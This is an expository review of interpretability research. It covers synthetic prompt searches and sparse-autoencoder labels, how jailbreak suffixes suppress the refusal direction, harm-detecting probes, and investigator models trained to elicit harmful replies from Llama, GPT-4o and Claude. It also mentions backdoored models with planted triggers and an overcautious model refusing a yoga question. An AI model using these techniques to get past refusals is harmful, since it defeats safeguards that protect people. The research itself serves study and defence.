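A visualisation can also be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) added a few units to an image classifier, including a small detector that distinguishes photographs from visualisations. One of the modified units still responded to feathers in photographs, but during visualisation the detector switched it to a different signal, and the resulting picture showed a donut. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

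Because a network like this has to be built deliberately, Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. They fed the visualisation for each class back into the network and compared the resulting activations with those from photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation's activations were about as unlike those from photographs of its own class as activations from photographs of a different class were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

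Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function peaks gives little information about its other values. For example, two neurons can respond most strongly to the same picture even though one responds almost as strongly to every dog and the other does not respond to dogs. The proof limits what a visualisation can guarantee, but the 82% result suggests that the peak is often a fair guide in practice. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

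### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

In a language model, the researcher first has to decide what to activate. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, because the network's features overlap. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the superposition experiments are meant to separate them. An SAE learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the standard form:

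f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₃

Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the layer. The b terms are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

Suppose one feature at strength 3 rebuilds x with a squared error of 0.5, and three features with a total strength of 5 rebuild it with a squared error of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the error plus λ times the total strength is 0.8 for one feature and 0.6 for three, so training favours three. With λ = 0.3, the sums are 1.4 and 1.6, so training favours one.

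Training doesn't label a model's features, so researchers usually label one by running the model over a large collection of texts, listing those that activate the feature most, and looking for what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such lists along with labels that language models have written from them. One pass over the texts covers thousands of features, so the method takes little compute per feature, but it can find only patterns that appear in those texts.

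Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that labelling a neuron by the sentences that most activate it can be misleading, because sentences from one dataset can suggest a clear label that doesn't fit those from another. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the language model BERT asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

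Two annotators then looked at many lists of ten top sentences without knowing which were real and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the random lists. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions in the activations, which have no special role in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the furthest sentences in almost any direction resemble one another. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects that theme. SAE features may do better than neurons, but their labels are based on the same kind of list.

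### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A synthetic prompt can go beyond any fixed collection of texts, but text is harder to optimise than pixels. One approach is to optimise the embeddings freely and then round each to the nearest token, but the rounded prompt may barely activate the target. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, swap whole tokens instead, using the gradient to shortlist replacements as the trigger searches did. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), also deals with a second difficulty, which is that the prompts with the highest activation tend to be gibberish. It maximises

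activation(t) − λ·C(t)

where t is the prompt and C(t) is its cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, with p the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Ordinary 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large text collection, average 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as within the normal range.

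No single λ suits every feature, so EPO runs eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient and shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy that scores best, even if the same copy wins several places.
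5. Every 30 rounds, pick a λ at random, keep only the best prompt for it and rebuild the population from there. This helps the search escape from dead ends.
6. Stop after 300 rounds, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

Two real results show how λ works. One prompt, ending in "so for example", reached an activation of 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48. Another, much less readable, reached 10.16 with a cross-entropy of 8.16. Each prompt's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. The less readable prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1, by 9.34 to 6.99, but the more readable one scores higher at λ = 1, by 3.86 to 2.00. The output is a range of prompts, from fluent ones to less readable ones with higher activations, and the researcher chooses which to examine.

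### The "example" neuron

Both prompts were built to activate neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on this neuron 60 times from different starting points. Nearly every prompt with an activation above 5 contained a phrase for introducing an example, such as "for example", "i.e." or "eg". The Spanish "ejemplo" also worked, as did the misspelling "exmaple", which a researcher would have to scan a lot of text to find.

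EPO also combined the phrases, as in "(ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", which produced activations of 6.71 and 8.85. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds more strongly the more of these phrases a prompt contains. The surrounding text also differed between prompts, so a cleaner test would add the phrases one at a time to the same sentence.

The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so anyone who ran the search only once might have missed the pattern. The description also holds only for the highest activations, because many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the strongest prompts had no common theme. They contained words like "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not say what the neuron does.

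EPO's prompts for the "example" neuron were compared with the 64 examples that activated it most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. At higher cross-entropies, they reached activations that nothing in the dataset did. EPO did less well on randomly chosen directions in seven layers. It beat a scan of 100 million tokens when its prompts were unrestricted. The scan did slightly better when the prompts had to stay below a cross-entropy of 6, so much of EPO's advantage on these directions came from text that nobody would write.

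### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such searches, with 205 SAE features to activate, 500 short stories to alter and ten models with planted triggers. Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. The paper also adds two versions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically has OpenAI's GPT-4o write variations on the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus some chosen at random, and has a second model rewrite the rest.

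The table gives results for features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. GCG, which the trojan competition's best entry used, searches without a fluency term. GPT-4o wrote prompts on its own after seeing each feature's label and top dataset examples.

| Method | Features on which it beat the top dataset examples | Average activation, as a multiple of the dataset maximum |
|---|---|---|
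| EPO | 95% | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.6 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.8 |
| GCG | 69% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 0.5 |

The multiples are less reliable than the win rates. No dataset example should exceed 1 on this scale, but for one feature they reach 35, so the maximum used for scaling was presumably much too low in some cases. The win rates also depend on how much text the dataset search covered.

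A high score doesn't mean a prompt is informative. In the story task, the search rewrites one sentence to change which word the model expects next. One story ends with economists judging a healthcare plan, and the search had to make "rash" more likely than "sound". EPO wrote about shingles and fever, which suggested "rash" in the sense of a skin complaint rather than "hasty". In 8 of the 20 stories Graham and colleagues checked by hand, EPO had inserted the target word itself.

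EPO did worse on planted triggers. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one, probably because the search gains nothing from finding one token of a phrase that works only as a whole. Graham and colleagues tried an internal target instead for a model that gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested an audit. They trained a probe to detect the trigger and used EPO to find prompts that pushed the activations in the probe's direction. These prompts set off the behaviour almost every time. An internal target can therefore be much easier to search for, but they needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, so this method can't find an unknown trigger.

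### ADAPT and the cost of fluency

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) looked at why these searches fail. GCG runs that started from the same prompt ended at quite different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the dataset maximum. Starting from text the model had written beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. The gradient was also a poor guide to which token swaps would help. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly through the gradient's shortlist, although the largest improvements were more common near the top.

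Their method, ADAPT, spends more effort on exploring:

1. Grow prompts from single tokens in three separate groups, adding tokens that the model considers likely, either at the end or in the middle. Keep the prompts with the highest activation.
2. In each of 25 rounds, swap tokens using either the gradient or the model's own predictions, with equal probability.
3. Reserve two places for each group, so that one early success can't crowd out the others.
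4. Penalise unlikely text only lightly at first, and more heavily in later rounds.

In a test on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, higher than EPO on 78.6%, and higher than BEAST on 84.0%. BEAST is a search that adds likely tokens without using gradients.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features in this test, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. In ContextBench, most of GCG's prompts were rejected as too unnatural, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone. Their version of GCG also optimised six prompts independently, whereas EPO's population tends to fill up with small variations on one prompt.

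They then tested whether penalizing prompts that aren't fluent helps. When they ran GCG on 50 features, most of them difficult, heavier penalties lowered the activations. A penalty might still have made the prompts easier to understand, so three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change GCG's scores. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Among GCG's prompts, those with higher activation tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645), and nearly all of those with higher activation than the best dataset example were interpretable.

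This is good evidence that an ungrammatical prompt can still show what a feature responds to, but weaker evidence that people can learn anything new from such prompts. The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples before scoring the prompts, and a prompt that showed a clear pattern different from those examples could score at most 4. A prompt that showed that the explanation was wrong would therefore have lost marks.

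The link between activation and readability may also hold only for features of this kind. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) used EPO to push models away from traits such as sycophancy. Its strongest prompts were often nonsensical fragments in several languages.

### Correcting a label or leaving the normal range

Graham and colleagues give two cases in which the search seems to have corrected a label. The top dataset examples for one feature were about recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts, which mentioned famous people from the past, activated it more strongly. Neuronpedia's description of another feature didn't mention that it responds mostly to the number "1", and the prompts GPT-4o wrote after reading that description activated the feature only weakly.

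The higher activation does not prove either new label right, but both cases are promising because each label predicts how its feature will respond to ordinary text. If the first feature responds to famous people of any period, a normal encyclopedia article about a silent-film star should activate it about as strongly as one about a current singer. If the synthetic prompt activates it but such articles do not, the old label may have been accurate for everything the model normally reads.

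Han and colleagues automate this kind of check. Their system, SAGE, uses GPT-5 to propose labels, write short texts that should activate the feature if a label is right, and revise the label after measuring the result. Neuronpedia described one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as detecting contractions with "n't". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature's label described locks in computer code but didn't specify the limits of the pattern. SAGE confirmed that a sentence about turning a door lock had no effect. SAGE made these corrections with ordinary sentences that the old labels got wrong or didn't cover, and didn't need extreme activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop that also tests deliberately misleading texts.

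SAGE's scores also show that writing text that activates a feature and predicting the feature's activations are different skills. Han and colleagues tested 12 layers across three models, with ten features in each. In every layer, texts written from SAGE's labels activated the features more reliably than texts written from Neuronpedia's, sometimes by a wide margin (0.67 against 0.12 in one case, on a scale from 0 to 1). But when the labels were used to predict activations on held-out text, SAGE's advantage was 0.05 or less in eight of the 12 layers.

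Prompts such as "ie for example" lie outside the normal range because hardly anyone writes that way. They give no reason to change the label "phrases that introduce examples", but they suggest how the neuron combines evidence. Cardoso and colleagues deliberately produced a similarly odd prompt by activating two features at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. It contained the words "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. This shows that the two features can be active together, but not how often they are.

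A version of the test that Geirhos and colleagues ran on images could help identify such prompts. A researcher would compare the other features active on the synthetic prompt with those active on ordinary texts that activate the same target feature. If the prompt activates many features that those texts don't, as PGD images did in Gorton and Lewis's experiment, the target's high activation may come partly from interference between features.

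Synthetic prompts and top dataset examples both reveal little about weaker activations, such as those below 5 in the "example" neuron. The simplest remedy is to read texts sampled at several levels of activation, which requires a dataset.

A label based on inputs also leaves out what the feature does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that responds to "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Researchers can find such effects by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Steering could also show whether an activation three times the normal maximum strengthens the feature's usual effect on the output or produces a different one.

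## Jailbreak suffixes, probes and the mechanism of refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks add a suffix to the request, a string of tokens that looks meaningless to people. Researchers find these suffixes by automated search. A suffix that works on many requests is a kind of universal trigger. Researchers can't see a pattern in a meaningless suffix to look for in the training data, as with the gibberish trigger for GPT-2, so they have compared the model's activations with and without the suffix.

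### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. For each layer and each template token, they computed

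r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They tested these candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least. This is the refusal direction. To add it, they replaced each activation x in the layer it came from with x + r. To remove it, they changed every activation in every layer to

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

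where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose activations have two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful instruction with activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r̂, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. Adding r to a harmless instruction at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 6), close to the harmful average.

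Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removal changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the drop in refusals didn't come from general damage to the model.

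The direction strongly affects refusal, but refusal does not depend on it alone. With its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but adding them had much the same effect on behaviour.

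### Where a suffix acts

Arditi and colleagues then examined one suffix that stopped Qwen 1.8B, their smallest model, from refusing. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random strings of the same length as the suffix. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the instructions alone and for those with random strings. With the suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions.

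The researchers traced part of this change to attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. With the suffix added, the eight heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction contributed much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. The researchers studied one suffix on one small model and didn't test whether restoring the direction would bring the refusal back.

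Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes on 741 harmful instructions, mainly using Gemma 2 2B. They took 1,000 successful attacks and prevented different groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the template tokens, but attacks only occasionally failed when they did it to other groups, such as the first words of the reply.

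Blocking the suffix's influence might defeat an attack only because the model no longer begins with a word like "Sure", on which the rest of the reply might depend. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking their influence on the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

Researchers also tried to make failed attacks succeed. For 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction, they took the successful run's attention outputs at the template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply, and copied them into the failed run. The model then complied in most cases, although its prompt still contained the suffix that had failed. So most of the suffix's effect passes through those tokens.

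To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, they split the attention output Y at the last template token into the parts that come from different earlier tokens:

share of tokens T = (Y_T·Y) / ‖Y‖²

Y_T is the part of Y that comes from the tokens T, and the shares of all tokens add up to 1. Suppose Y is (4, 3), the sum of (4, 1) from the suffix, (−1, 1) from the request and (1, 1) from everything else. The shares are then 0.76, −0.04 and 0.28. The request's share is close to zero because its contribution, though not zero itself, has almost no component in the direction of Y.

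The suffixes' share, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of other added text, including random words, formatting requests and a handwritten jailbreak. The request's share fell sharply. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have larger shares, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one layer, and this held even among attacks that the model refused. The share therefore reflects a property of the suffix, not just whether the attack succeeded.

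If these contributions cause the jailbreak, weakening them should stop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the connections from the user's message to the template tokens, picked the 1% with the most attention, and cut their contributions to a tenth. They did this without using information about which tokens belonged to the suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General knowledge score before | General knowledge score after |
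|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The models' scores on a separate test of following ordinary instructions fell by at most 2.2 points. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the edit was based on a prediction about the mechanism and left other behaviour mostly unchanged. The attacks that still worked after the edit, including nearly a quarter of those on Llama, may work in another way, or the edit may have missed part of their effect.

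The study measured the size of the suffix's contribution but not what it does. Crowding out the request could weaken the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues found on Qwen. But *JailbreakLens* (2024), which tracked attention heads linked to refusing and to complying, found that suffixes raised the compliance heads' signal from −0.02 to 0.98 without lowering the refusal heads' signal. A suffix may therefore work partly by strengthening the signal to comply.

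### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful instructions, which the models nearly always refuse, with activations on harmless ones, which they accept. The direction could therefore represent either the harm in the request or the coming refusal, and they left open which it was. They also noted an apparent conflict with earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who had found a representation of harmfulness that suffixes barely changed. Both findings could be right if models represent harm and refusal separately.

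Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They used plain instructions that the models had handled wrongly, either accepting a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions than to those for accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, the reverse was true. So activations at the first position seem to reflect whether the instruction is harmful, and those at the second whether the model is about to refuse. The second position is among the template tokens where Ben-Tov and colleagues located the effect of suffixes.

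Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the average activations at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, it was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine similarity about 0.1). Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions had different roles.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes whether the model classifies a request as harmful.

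The cake example is weaker evidence about the refusal direction than it looks, because a refusal might also begin with "No". In Zhao and colleagues' second example, a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If the direction simply makes words of refusal more likely, it would produce "No" in both cases, whatever the model's judgement of the request. The two directions clearly have different effects, but the test can't show that the refusal direction doesn't change that judgement.

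Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same separation among SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the features closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama turned up in every category, while others turned up only in some.

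Suppressing the features shared across categories stopped refusals more often than suppressing a category's own features, so Yeo and colleagues called the shared ones refusal features and the rest harm features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the refusal features' activation by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets of features 100 times as large. This suggests that harm features activate refusal features, which produce the refusal. The names are provisional, though, because they depend on how widely a feature is shared, and the search considered only features close to the refusal direction.

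Yeo and colleagues used this split to study harmful requests reworded to look innocent. A language model rewrote each one to make the harm obvious again, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the model under study refused the obvious version. The table shows how much less the features activated on the disguised version.

| Model | Result of the disguise | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
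|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model refused | 10% | 5% |

Successful disguises mainly lowered the refusal signal in Llama, leaving most of the harm signal in place, but lowered both signals in Gemma. The researchers couldn't get meaningless suffixes to work on either model, so the study's suffix results come from readable text that reframes the request. These readable suffixes lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Ben-Tov and colleagues did get meaningless suffixes to work on versions of both models, probably because they ran the search differently.

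### Reading harm when the model complies

A probe can often still detect that a request is harmful when the model complies, but this depends on the jailbreak and the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. They used this to build a detector that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. Its accuracy on persuasion jailbreaks was 75% for Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm reading at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. But the kinds of jailbreak that lowered it most weren't the ones that succeeded most often, so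 this drop can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

On ordinary prompts, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a probe trained on those prompts could be detecting either one. An adversarial suffix separates them, because the request stays the same but the model no longer refuses. The suffix may work because the model no longer registers the harm, or the model may register it and comply anyway. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations only by examining the activations during the attack. Search therefore complements probing by supplying examples, otherwise rare, in which the model complies although its activations still contain the information that the request is harmful, which the probe can detect.

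A successful probe also doesn't show that the model would refuse if the signal were stronger. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a jailbreak in which the attacker supplies the start of the reply. A monitor reading a harm direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B caught every harmful request under this attack, with no false alarms. The researchers then tried to restore refusals by adding the same direction to the activations. At the best settings, the model refused 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but it also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Adding the direction mostly made the model more likely to refuse any request.

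### Probes trained on ordinary prompts

Probes can also learn shortcuts from their training data, much as the SNLI models did. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of several models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful prompts from two other datasets.

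The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled between 63% and 92% of these prompts harmful. When a language model reworded the same innocent prompts, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of them correctly, so they had relied heavily on phrasing. They also labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. One of the harmful training sets consisted of questions and the harmless set of instructions, so a probe could have learned partly to tell questions from commands.

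These tests used new datasets, not jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues did test probes on jailbreaks, after training them only on ordinary prompts. They wanted a probe that predicts refusal, so they counted "harmless" as the right label for a harmful request when the jailbreak succeeded. A probe on Llama's full activations scored 3% because it labelled 97% of the successful attacks harmful. On Gemma, the figure was 48%.

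Llama's 97% is not strong evidence that the harm stayed readable, because the test, as Yeo and colleagues describe it, contained only harmful requests, some ordinary and some disguised. A probe that labelled everything harmful would have done as well, and a probe trained on random SAE features labelled almost everything harmful. The test would need disguised *harmless* requests to show whether a probe had detected harm.

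Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, included difficult harmless prompts in their tests of Gemma 2 9B, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a harmful text. They counted a harmful request as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded. Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, including on new datasets and on two jailbreaks they hadn't been trained on. But the training data contained four other jailbreaks, one of them a meaningless suffix, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained only on ordinary prompts would recognize harmful requests with suffixes attached. Smith and colleagues had removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts before training, which may partly explain why their probes' results differed from those of Wang and colleagues.

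Probes that used only a small set of SAE features did worse than those that used the full activations. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman found the same on four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Yeo and colleagues had reported that SAE features worked better, but their probe predicted whether the model would refuse rather than whether the request was harmful.

### Other jailbreaks and newer models

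Jailbreaks that people can read don't all work the way suffixes seem to. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of readable jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and found that each had a different combination of signals just before the reply.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Stays active | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Stays active |
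| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The attacks in the second row succeeded while the refusal direction was active, which is a problem for any account in which jailbreaks work by suppressing it. Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing the harmful reply, though more weakly for requests hidden in code. They measured the signal for each kind of attack at the token where it peaked, which makes the return look as strong as possible.

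Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested for a common mechanism more directly. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attacks would succeed on each of five models. Accuracy was at least 70% on methods in the training data, and above 80% for three of the models. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. If every jailbreak worked by changing the same internal signal, the probes should have transferred better. But the probes may have learned to recognise individual methods, which would lower their accuracy on a new one even if the mechanism were the same.

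The mechanism Ben-Tov and colleagues describe is therefore best treated as an explanation of one family of suffixes. Their own comparison supports this, because the handwritten jailbreak they tested contributed much less at the template tokens than the suffixes did.

There is less evidence on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B, and adding or removing it had the expected effects. Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families. Neither study repeated the suffix experiments, which Arditi and Ben-Tov and their colleagues ran on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Those models also began their answers immediately after the template tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning first produces many more tokens before its answer. If the harm signal returns during that reasoning, as it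 did during replies in Chua and colleagues' tests, the model might refuse despite the suffix.

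## Investigator models that search for the prompts behind a behaviour

An investigator is a language model that writes prompts to elicit a behaviour from another model. Most of its prompts are ordinary sentences, whereas suffix searches usually return text that people can't read. Many suffix searches also start again for each new request, while a trained investigator can propose a prompt for a new behaviour without a fresh search. Ethan Perez and colleagues tried an early version in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), where they used reinforcement learning to train one model to write questions that drew harmful replies from another. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) They searched for harm in general, while later investigators start from a description of one particular behaviour.

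### Working backwards from a reply

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat the search as a problem of inference. They fix a reply y and ask which prompts x could have led the target model to write it. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) is proportional to p(x)·p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target replies y to the prompt x. The other factor, p(x), is the probability that the target assigns to the text of the prompt, which roughly measures how natural the prompt is.

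Suppose only two prompts can make a model write a certain odd sentence. One is a command to repeat the sentence, which has a p(x) of one in a million and works 90% of the time. The other is a question about the sentence's topic, which has a p(x) of one in 10,000 and works 5% of the time. Multiplying p(x) by the success rate gives 0.9 in a million for the command and 5 in a million for the question. By Bayes' rule, if the model wrote the sentence, there is an 85% chance that the prompt was the question. A search that only maximised the success rate would return the command instead.

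The investigator, p_θ, learns to write prompts for any given reply. Its training aims to maximise

E[log p(y | x)] + β1·H(p_θ) − β2·H(p_θ, p)

The first term rewards prompts that make the reply likely. H(p_θ) is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which rises with their variety, and H(p_θ, p) is their cross-entropy under the target, which rises as they become less natural. If β1 and β2 are both 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule exactly. Training has three stages:

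1. **Supervised training.** The target continues a million pieces of web text, and the investigator learns to recover each piece from its continuation. This data is cheap, because running a model forwards is much easier than working backwards.
2. **Preference optimisation.** The investigator writes several prompts for a reply, and training makes those that give the reply a higher probability more likely relative to the others.
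3. **Frank–Wolfe.** Stage 2 runs again with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have written. The final investigator is an average of all the rounds.

Stage 3 is needed because stage 2 tends to settle on one trick, which is to tell the target to repeat the reply. The new reward is

log p(y | x) − λ·log p_prev(x | y)

where p_prev is the average of the earlier investigators. Let λ be 0.5. If the command to repeat has log p(y | x) = −0.5 and log p_prev = −10, its reward is 4.5. A new kind of prompt with values of −4 and −40 gets 16, so training favours it although it works less well. Gibberish would also be new, but a separate penalty on unnatural text discourages it.

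In a test on continuations of web text, stage 2 improved the average score but cut the entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. The averaged investigator had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts also scored higher than those from stage 2. Investigators from later rounds had learned to start their prompts with a table of facts, or to write a passage that the reply would naturally continue.

### Harmful replies and common misconceptions

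Li and colleagues next trained investigators to get harmful text from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They tried 25 prompts for each target and counted only the best result. The table gives the success rates of the stage 2 investigators' prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and on other models.

| Model | Exact harmful strings | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, investigator first trained on synthetic chats |
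|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The investigators used for the middle two columns had supervised training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that may include jailbreaks people wrote. Replacing WildChat with machine-written conversations made no difference on Llama 3.1 8B, but the investigators no longer succeeded on Claude. The transfer to other companies' models may therefore have depended on tricks that people had already found. The test used only 50 requests, and the automatic grader sometimes counted failures as successes.

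For behaviours that have no single exact wording, Li and colleagues use a rubric, which is a question that another model answers about the reply. One investigator writes a reply that satisfies the rubric, and a second looks for a prompt that produces this reply. Li and colleagues made 3,600 rubrics from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The full method got Llama 3.1 8B to support the misconception for 85.2% of the rubrics.

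This is the source of the paper's "85% hallucination rate". The figure is the share of rubrics for which at least one of 25 prompts worked, not the rate at which the model makes things up. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a 7.4% chance per prompt would be enough to reach 85.2%. The investigator with only supervised training already scored 81.7%, and pooling the prompts from three rounds, 75 per rubric, raised the figure to 93%.

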